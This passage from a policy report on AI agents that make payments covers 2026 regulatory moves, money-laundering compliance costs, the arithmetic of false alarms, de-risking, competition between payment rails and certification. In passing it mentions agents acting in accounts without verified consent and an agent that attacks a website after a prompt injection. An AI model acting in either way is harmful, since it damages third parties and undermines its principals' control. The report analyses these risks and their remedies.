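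Conduct rules are likely to vary more between countries than sanctions do. Online gambling is legal for adults in Britain and illegal in many other places. A bank can apply the law of the country where its customer lives, but a stablecoin's contract has no record of where anyone lives, so its issuer would have to apply one country's rule to everyone or rely on an identity credential. National restrictions can also conflict with trade law. Antigua, which licensed gambling sites, challenged American restrictions on them at the World Trade Organization and won. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to suspend up to $21 million a year in trade obligations to the United States.

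The law may also require payment data to stay in the country. Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store data on Indian payments only in India. A shared register that tracked one principal's spending across several countries would have to accommodate rules like this.

### What regulators asked for in 2026

Financial authorities paid a lot of attention to agents in 2026, mostly asking who an agent acts for and who answers for it. Britain has gone furthest. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills Review of AI's long-term effects on retail finance recommended that the FCA develop a trusted framework for agentic finance. In October the FCA announced such a framework in a speech, Rusu's *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). It would cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s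 FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

None of those headings requires a payment company to judge a purchase. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu reports that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments from agents and what liabilities accepting them would create. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the FCA wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers. The FCA's advice to consumers describes approving each transaction or setting limits in advance, both of which are ways for a principal to control its own agent.

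Other British regulators have taken a similar position. On 30 October, the joint forum of the FCA and the competition, data protection and communications regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), which explains how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November, the regulators wrote to ministers about their expectations of companies that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026). According to Clifford Chance's notes, the Treasury has also signalled that its modernised payment rules will address agents.

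The US House Financial Services Committee held a hearing on 2 September. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reports that Heath Tarbert of Circle told the committee that agents need programmable payment rails that run around the clock. Circle sells such rails, so this is a commercial position as well as a policy one. Lawmakers asked about settlement through smart contracts and about the identity controls needed when software starts a transaction.

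Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave a speech on 16 November titled *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026), he said large banks have seen agents trying to act inside retail customers' accounts and can't always verify an agent's identity or whether the customer agreed to what it is doing. He also warned that agents watching for better interest rates or signs of trouble could move deposits so fast that a bank run would develop in minutes.

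His remedies, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), a report in a Hong Kong financial newspaper, include technical controls on what agents can do and checks that the customer has explicitly consented to specific actions. He also called for constraints on agents based on both rules and values. These constraints come closer to a conduct rule, but those based on values would have to be built into the agent, because a payment system cannot apply them. A bank could, however, use data it already has to enforce a limit on how fast agents may withdraw deposits, provided it could tell which withdrawals came from agents. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) found the same two concerns in officials' remarks on opposite sides of the world that day: institutions must answer for the agents they deploy, and they must find out whether customers'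 agents have authority to move money.

American policy on agentic AI is still divided. Federal banking agencies left it out of their guidance during the year, while state attorneys general want Congress to address it, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. These recommendations apply to whoever deploys the agent, whichever payment system it uses.

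The Bank of England has come nearest to Denton's proposal. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the Bank has mentioned possible rules specifically for agents, and has said that markets need kill switches in case agents endanger the whole system. Such a switch would be for emergencies, and using it wouldn't require anyone to judge the purpose of a particular agent's small transaction.

Even requirements limited to identity and accountability may fall mostly on payment companies. Participants at the roundtable worried that regulators can reach banks and other licensed firms much more easily than the companies that write agents and protocols. Banks would then carry most of the duties for systems they neither built nor control, and would have good reason to refuse agents altogether.

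## What enforcement would cost and who would gain control

Money-laundering law already requires banks to identify customers and to monitor and report suspicious activity, and penalises them for missing too much. It is the closest measured precedent for conduct rules on agents, because banks have to judge conduct from payments, and a drug dealer's payments can look much like a shopkeeper's.

### What money-laundering controls cost and recover

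The best-known estimate comes from Pol (2020), who concluded in *Anti-money laundering* that anti-money-laundering controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times what authorities recover. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) puts the amounts at about $3 billion intercepted each year out of an estimated $3 trillion, against more than $300 billion in compliance costs.

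All of these numbers are uncertain, and Pol admits that the data are poorly validated. Criminals hide their income, so nobody knows the total. At an expert panel hosted by Department of Justice Canada, one member called such totals "statistical pornography". *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) reports estimates of the intercepted share from 0.1% to 1.1%. At 1.1%, authorities would take $33 billion of the $3 trillion, and compliance would cost nine times the amount recovered instead of a hundred times. Official cost data are also limited. In April 2026 the US Treasury was still seeking comments on a pilot survey of compliance costs (Orrick, *Treasury requests comment on proposed voluntary survey of BSA/AML compliance costs*, 2026).

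Recoveries would also be the wrong measure if the controls deterred crime. Fracassi and colleagues tested for deterrence using the Financial Action Task Force's evaluations of countries, which are scheduled well in advance. Countries make most of their improvements while under evaluation, so the researchers compared them with countries still awaiting evaluation. Detected money laundering rose by 31%, but drug trafficking, human trafficking and fraud showed no measurable change within four years. The crime data are noisy and four years may be too short, so this doesn't rule out a modest effect. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, likewise found no evidence that laundering has become harder or more expensive, but they did find some evidence that the system helps to prosecute criminals.

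The newest American figures also suggest that the reports help more with investigating known suspects than with finding new ones. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), financial firms filed 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. Only 11.7% of the tax agency's new criminal investigations began with one of these filings, but in 88.6% the main subject appeared in at least one. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that in 2023 law enforcement looked at less than 3% of the cash reports filed over the previous decade.

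In the 2025 fiscal year, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in thefts to FinCEN's programme for freezing stolen money, and its partners froze half of that amount. That share is much higher than Pol's 0.1%, but the two rates aren't comparable because the victims had already identified the payments. Still, it's a reason to expect more from acting quickly on a specific complaint than from searching everyone's payments for misconduct.

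Screening payments for suspicious activity produces many false alarms. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 American banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank that kept track, law enforcement followed up on 4% of reports, so perhaps one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. The institute lobbies for large banks, which want lighter compliance duties, and its measure doesn't count investigators' use of the reports when they search them without contacting the bank. Still, a system for agents could easily have a worse ratio, since agents may make far more payments.

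### A million payments and 100 violations

Suppose agents make a million payments and 100 of them break a conduct rule, such as the ban on renting computers for break-ins. A filter catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other payments. It therefore raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. If a person reviews each alarm at a cost of $5, the bill is $50,445, or about five cents for every payment made. In general,

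review cost per payment = c × (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where c is the cost of one review, b is the share of payments that break the rule, d is the share of violations that the filter catches, and f is the share of lawful payments that it flags. When violations are rare, nearly all the cost comes from false alarms. The bill here would be almost the same if nobody broke the rule.

Five cents is trivial on a $40 rental, but it is about a sixth of the average x402 payment and five times a one-cent payment. Reviews cost about $560 for each violation stopped. That is worth paying to stop a break-in that would cost its victim thousands, but not to stop an agent from buying a lottery ticket.

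These inputs are illustrative, and real ones could be worse. The 19 banks spent about $2.4 billion on compliance, or $150 per alert, although that money also paid for identity checks and much else. The 1% error rate may be too low, since fraud systems can mistake a legitimate agent for a thief's bot. Participants in the discussion Clifford Chance recorded knew of no satisfactory solution.

Good test results can also mislead if violations are more common in the test than in real payments. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) reports a model that caught 60% of suspicious accounts and flagged 15% of innocent ones. Half its alarms were correct, because a fifth of the accounts in its synthetic data were suspicious. At the same error rates, the million agent payments would produce 60 correct alarms and about 150,000 false ones.

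Enforcing a principal's $500 budget avoids this problem because nobody has to review a guess. The calculation applies when a filter can enforce a rule only by inferring information it doesn't have, as with many of the conduct rules people most want.

### Cheaper ways to check

There are several ways to reduce the cost. For the size threshold below, suppose that 50,000 of the million payments exceed $1 and that these include 60 of the 100 violations. The costs exclude the software.

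| Method | Violations stopped | Lawful payments delayed or refused | Review cost per payment made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 5.0 cents |
| Check only payments over $1 | 54 | 499 | 0.3 cents |
| Review a random tenth of alarms, let the rest through | 9 | 1,000 | 0.5 cents |
| Let software clear about half the alarms first | 72 | 4,900 | 2.5 cents |
| Refuse every flagged payment without review | 90 | 9,999 | None |

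The size threshold cuts costs by more than 90% but stops 36 fewer violations than reviewing every alarm, and it would stop fewer still if agents split large purchases into small ones. Thresholds also affect some rules much more than others. According to GAO, doubling the US reporting thresholds would have cut the number of cash reports in 2018 by 65%, but the number of suspicious activity reports by only 21%.

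Random sampling lets through nine-tenths of the flagged violations, so it is useful mostly as a deterrent, and it does little to deter whoever controls an anonymous wallet with a small balance.

The row for software uses error rates from a model tested at DNB, a Norwegian bank. The model cut manual reviews by 51% while detecting 80% of suspicious cases, according to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025). Even with that improvement, the cost is still two and a half times the value of a one-cent payment, and another 18 violations get through. Better models should improve these results, but cheap automation can also create work. In a Thomson Reuters article, a specialist named Richards predicts that agentic AI will lead banks to file more suspicious activity reports, but "not necessarily better" ones.

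A system at OCBC, a Singaporean bank, has shown that most alerts don't have to be false alarms. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen funds. Analysts confirmed 61% of alerts under the old rules and 89% with the new system, even though the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month.

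The system scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but analysts can investigate only about 100, so it raises an alert only when the score is high. The 89% therefore doesn't measure how many mules the bank missed. The system also scores customers rather than single payments, using up to 180 days of history and records such as past police orders. A new agent wallet has no history, so a payment company would probably get better results by scoring the principal behind the agent, if it knew who that was.

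### Why companies would refuse too much

A payment company might refuse every flagged payment to avoid the cost of reviews. Suppose a network earns 80 cents on an agent's $40 purchase. If the filter flags the purchase, a $5 review would cost more than six times the fee, so the network saves money by refusing. The buyer may lose much more than the network, because one failed payment for data can delay a whole job.

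Penalties strengthen this incentive. Suppose the network also expects to pay $10,000 for each violation it lets through. It would earn $800,000 in fees on a million $40 purchases and pay $100,000 for the ten violations its filter missed, so serving agents would still be profitable. It would earn only $200 on a million one-cent payments at the same percentage fee. A single missed violation would cost 50 times that, so it would make business sense to refuse small payments from agents altogether.

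Banks seem to reason much like this. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering charges and faced more than $3 billion in penalties, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026). No regulator imposes a comparable penalty for turning away honest customers. John Court told Congress on behalf of the Bank Policy Institute that penalties for accidental omissions lead banks to report too much, and that inconsistent supervision leads them to drop customers (*Testimony of John Court*, 2026). Banks have an interest in saying this, but Reuter, a critic of the banks, also thinks they have reason to report too much.

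The industry calls it "de-risking" when banks drop customers or whole sectors to avoid such trouble. A study for Britain's FCA found banks closing the accounts of charities, small businesses, foreign nationals and financial technology firms to reduce compliance costs, according to Private Banker International. The APPG on Fair Business Banking (2024), a group of British parliamentarians, says people with ties to countries such as Somalia, Iran and Russia have also lost accounts. Gherson's *De-banking continues to rise in the UK* reports that British banks closed 453,230 accounts in 2025, about ten times as many as in 2016–17, and mostly cited financial crime. Some of those customers were presumably criminals, so the total doesn't show how many closures were mistakes.

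Banks can also refuse too few customers. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), which summarises Nazzari and Reuter's work, notes that launderers are often profitable customers and that nearly every large American and West European bank has paid fines over money laundering. These fines don't seem to have hurt the banks' share prices. Banks may therefore respond to penalties by dropping customers who bring in little money while keeping doubtful ones who bring in a lot. A hobbyist's shopping agent would probably lose access long before a platform with ten million users did.

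Changing the penalties could reduce mistaken refusals. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed that regulators take enforcement action only over serious or systemic failures, which would make companies less afraid of failing to catch a single illicit payment. A rule for agents could also charge companies for mistaken refusals, perhaps through a small fixed payment to the buyer. If the network had to pay $6 whenever it refused a lawful purchase without review, the $5 review would usually be cheaper. For one-cent payments, though, the network might not serve agents at all.

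### Strict and loose rails

A network that spends money on enforcement may lose business to one that doesn't. Adding five cents to a $40 purchase is unlikely to make anyone switch networks, but almost everyone would switch to avoid paying it on a one-cent purchase. Small payments would therefore be the first to move to networks with less enforcement.

Agents may speed this up because they can switch payment methods more readily than people. Clifford Chance's notes describe agents that could choose among banks, blockchains and wallets in real time. A principal could tell an agent to find the cheapest rail that accepts the payment. Principals who want to break a rule would also learn which rails enforce it.

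The main reply is that enforcement can attract business by creating trust. Merchants may prefer a payment system with strict rules if it reduces fraud and disputes, and buyers may prefer one that refunds them. Participants at the roundtable expected merchants to pay for any payment method that turned more visitors into buyers.

Fracassi and colleagues provide some evidence for both sides, though they studied countries, not payment networks. They found that in the four years after an evaluation, a country's cross-border trade fell by about 4%, while foreign direct investment rose by about 8%. They suggest that stricter controls add cost and delay to trade, whereas long-term investors care more about a sound financial system. By analogy, an agent buying a cent's worth of data would prefer a payment network with loose rules, while a firm letting its agent sign a year's supply contract might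 prefer a strict one.

This reply works best for rules that protect the buyer or seller. Both gain if a network keeps out fraudulent shops. Neither gains when the network stops a rental that would have harmed a stranger, so competition gives networks little reason to enforce that kind of rule. A legislature would have to impose it on all the major networks at once, or those that enforced it would bear the expense and lose customers to those that didn't.

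### Fragmented standards and fixed costs

A legislature currently has no single system in which to place a rule. Clifford Chance's notes list four major payment standards for agents that appeared within about a year: x402, AP2, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and MPP. Munday adds that some identity standards work only with particular card networks.

Each pairing of a payment protocol with an identity system needs its own connection, so a wallet company that wanted to support every pairing of four protocols and three identity systems would have to build and test 12 connections. If all seven used a common format, it would need only seven. A change to a conduct rule would require the same work again, and a mistake in one connection could leave a gap that offenders would look for.

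Shared standards should therefore lower costs. Fracassi and colleagues found a similar effect between countries, where trade fell much less if an evaluation brought a country's rules closer to those of its trading partners. Getting companies to agree is harder. The roundtable compared agents with open banking, the effort to let customers share their bank data with other firms. That effort had stalled partly because standards were fragmented and institutions were reluctant to share their systems. Munday thinks private companies should build compatible standards, while public bodies set expectations and, where appropriate, common requirements.

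Large firms can also spread fixed costs over more payments. If compliance software and staff cost $1 million a year, that comes to a tenth of a cent per payment for a wallet company that handles a billion payments a year, and ten cents for one that handles ten million. Firms also have to keep updating the software. American Express automated parts of its credit checks with fixed rules in the 1980s, but Davidovic and Tourpe note that fraudsters changed their methods faster than engineers could update such rules.

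There is some evidence from banking that costs like these favour large firms. Fracassi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agca, Slutzky and Zeume, which found that strict American anti-money-laundering rules shifted lending from small banks to large ones. One roundtable participant wanted lighter rules for new companies and those that handle few payments. This would help small firms survive, but it would also give offenders a reason to seek out the exempt companies. The exemption would therefore need a cap on how much each principal could spend through them.

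### The power to exclude rival agents

Whoever decides which agents are safe enough to make payments can also decide which companies get to compete. Suppose a card network accepts only agents that pass its security test. The test might keep out careless software, but it might also cost $200,000, take six months and have to be repeated after every update. Those requirements would favor Meta and OpenAI over a small company with a better shopping agent. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the network adopted the rule for safety, commercial advantage or both.

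Companies other than networks also have this power. Participants at the roundtable thought merchants would decide in practice which agents may buy from them, as Amazon did when it blocked Muse. They also expected technology companies to favour their own agents, citing Apple's phones, where only Apple's assistant, Siri, works across the whole system. If merchants came to trust just a few agent providers, switching between providers would become more expensive, and those providers would face less pressure to act in their users' interests.

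FBT Gibbons expects that antitrust law will eventually have to address the conditions that payment companies impose on agents. An open certification scheme would reduce the problem. Roundtable participants expected something like PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle card data, and thought uncertified agents would remain marginal. A scheme would be fairer if an independent body ran it, published the tests, gave reasons for each refusal and charged small developers less. The card networks would still have to accept every agent that passed. Otherwise, developers would bear the cost of certification and still need the networks' approval.

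### Insurance as an alternative

Liability insurance could put a price on the risk without anyone having to review every alarm. The roundtable discussed requiring insurance or a deposit for larger transactions, while smaller ones would rely on transparency. Suppose one purchase in 10,000 causes $1,000 of harm for which the agent's principal is liable. The expected loss is ten cents per purchase, so an insurer might charge 12 cents to cover its own costs too. That premium is affordable on a $40 rental but is 12 times the price of a one-cent query.

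An insurer would also have a reason to weigh the cost of each control against the claims it prevents. The filter in the earlier example costs about $560 for each violation it stops, so it would be worthwhile for an insurer facing $1,000 claims but not for one facing $100 claims. Unlike a network that fears a penalty, the insurer would lose premiums by turning away safe customers. It could offer lower prices to firms whose wallets had tight spending limits or whose agents had clean records.

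This depends on the law making somebody liable and on investigators being able to find that person. Insurers commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, because otherwise a criminal could insure against the cost of getting caught. Insurance therefore suits a firm whose agent attacks a website after a prompt injection much better than a firm that ordered the attack. A deposit that a court could seize would deter the second firm more.
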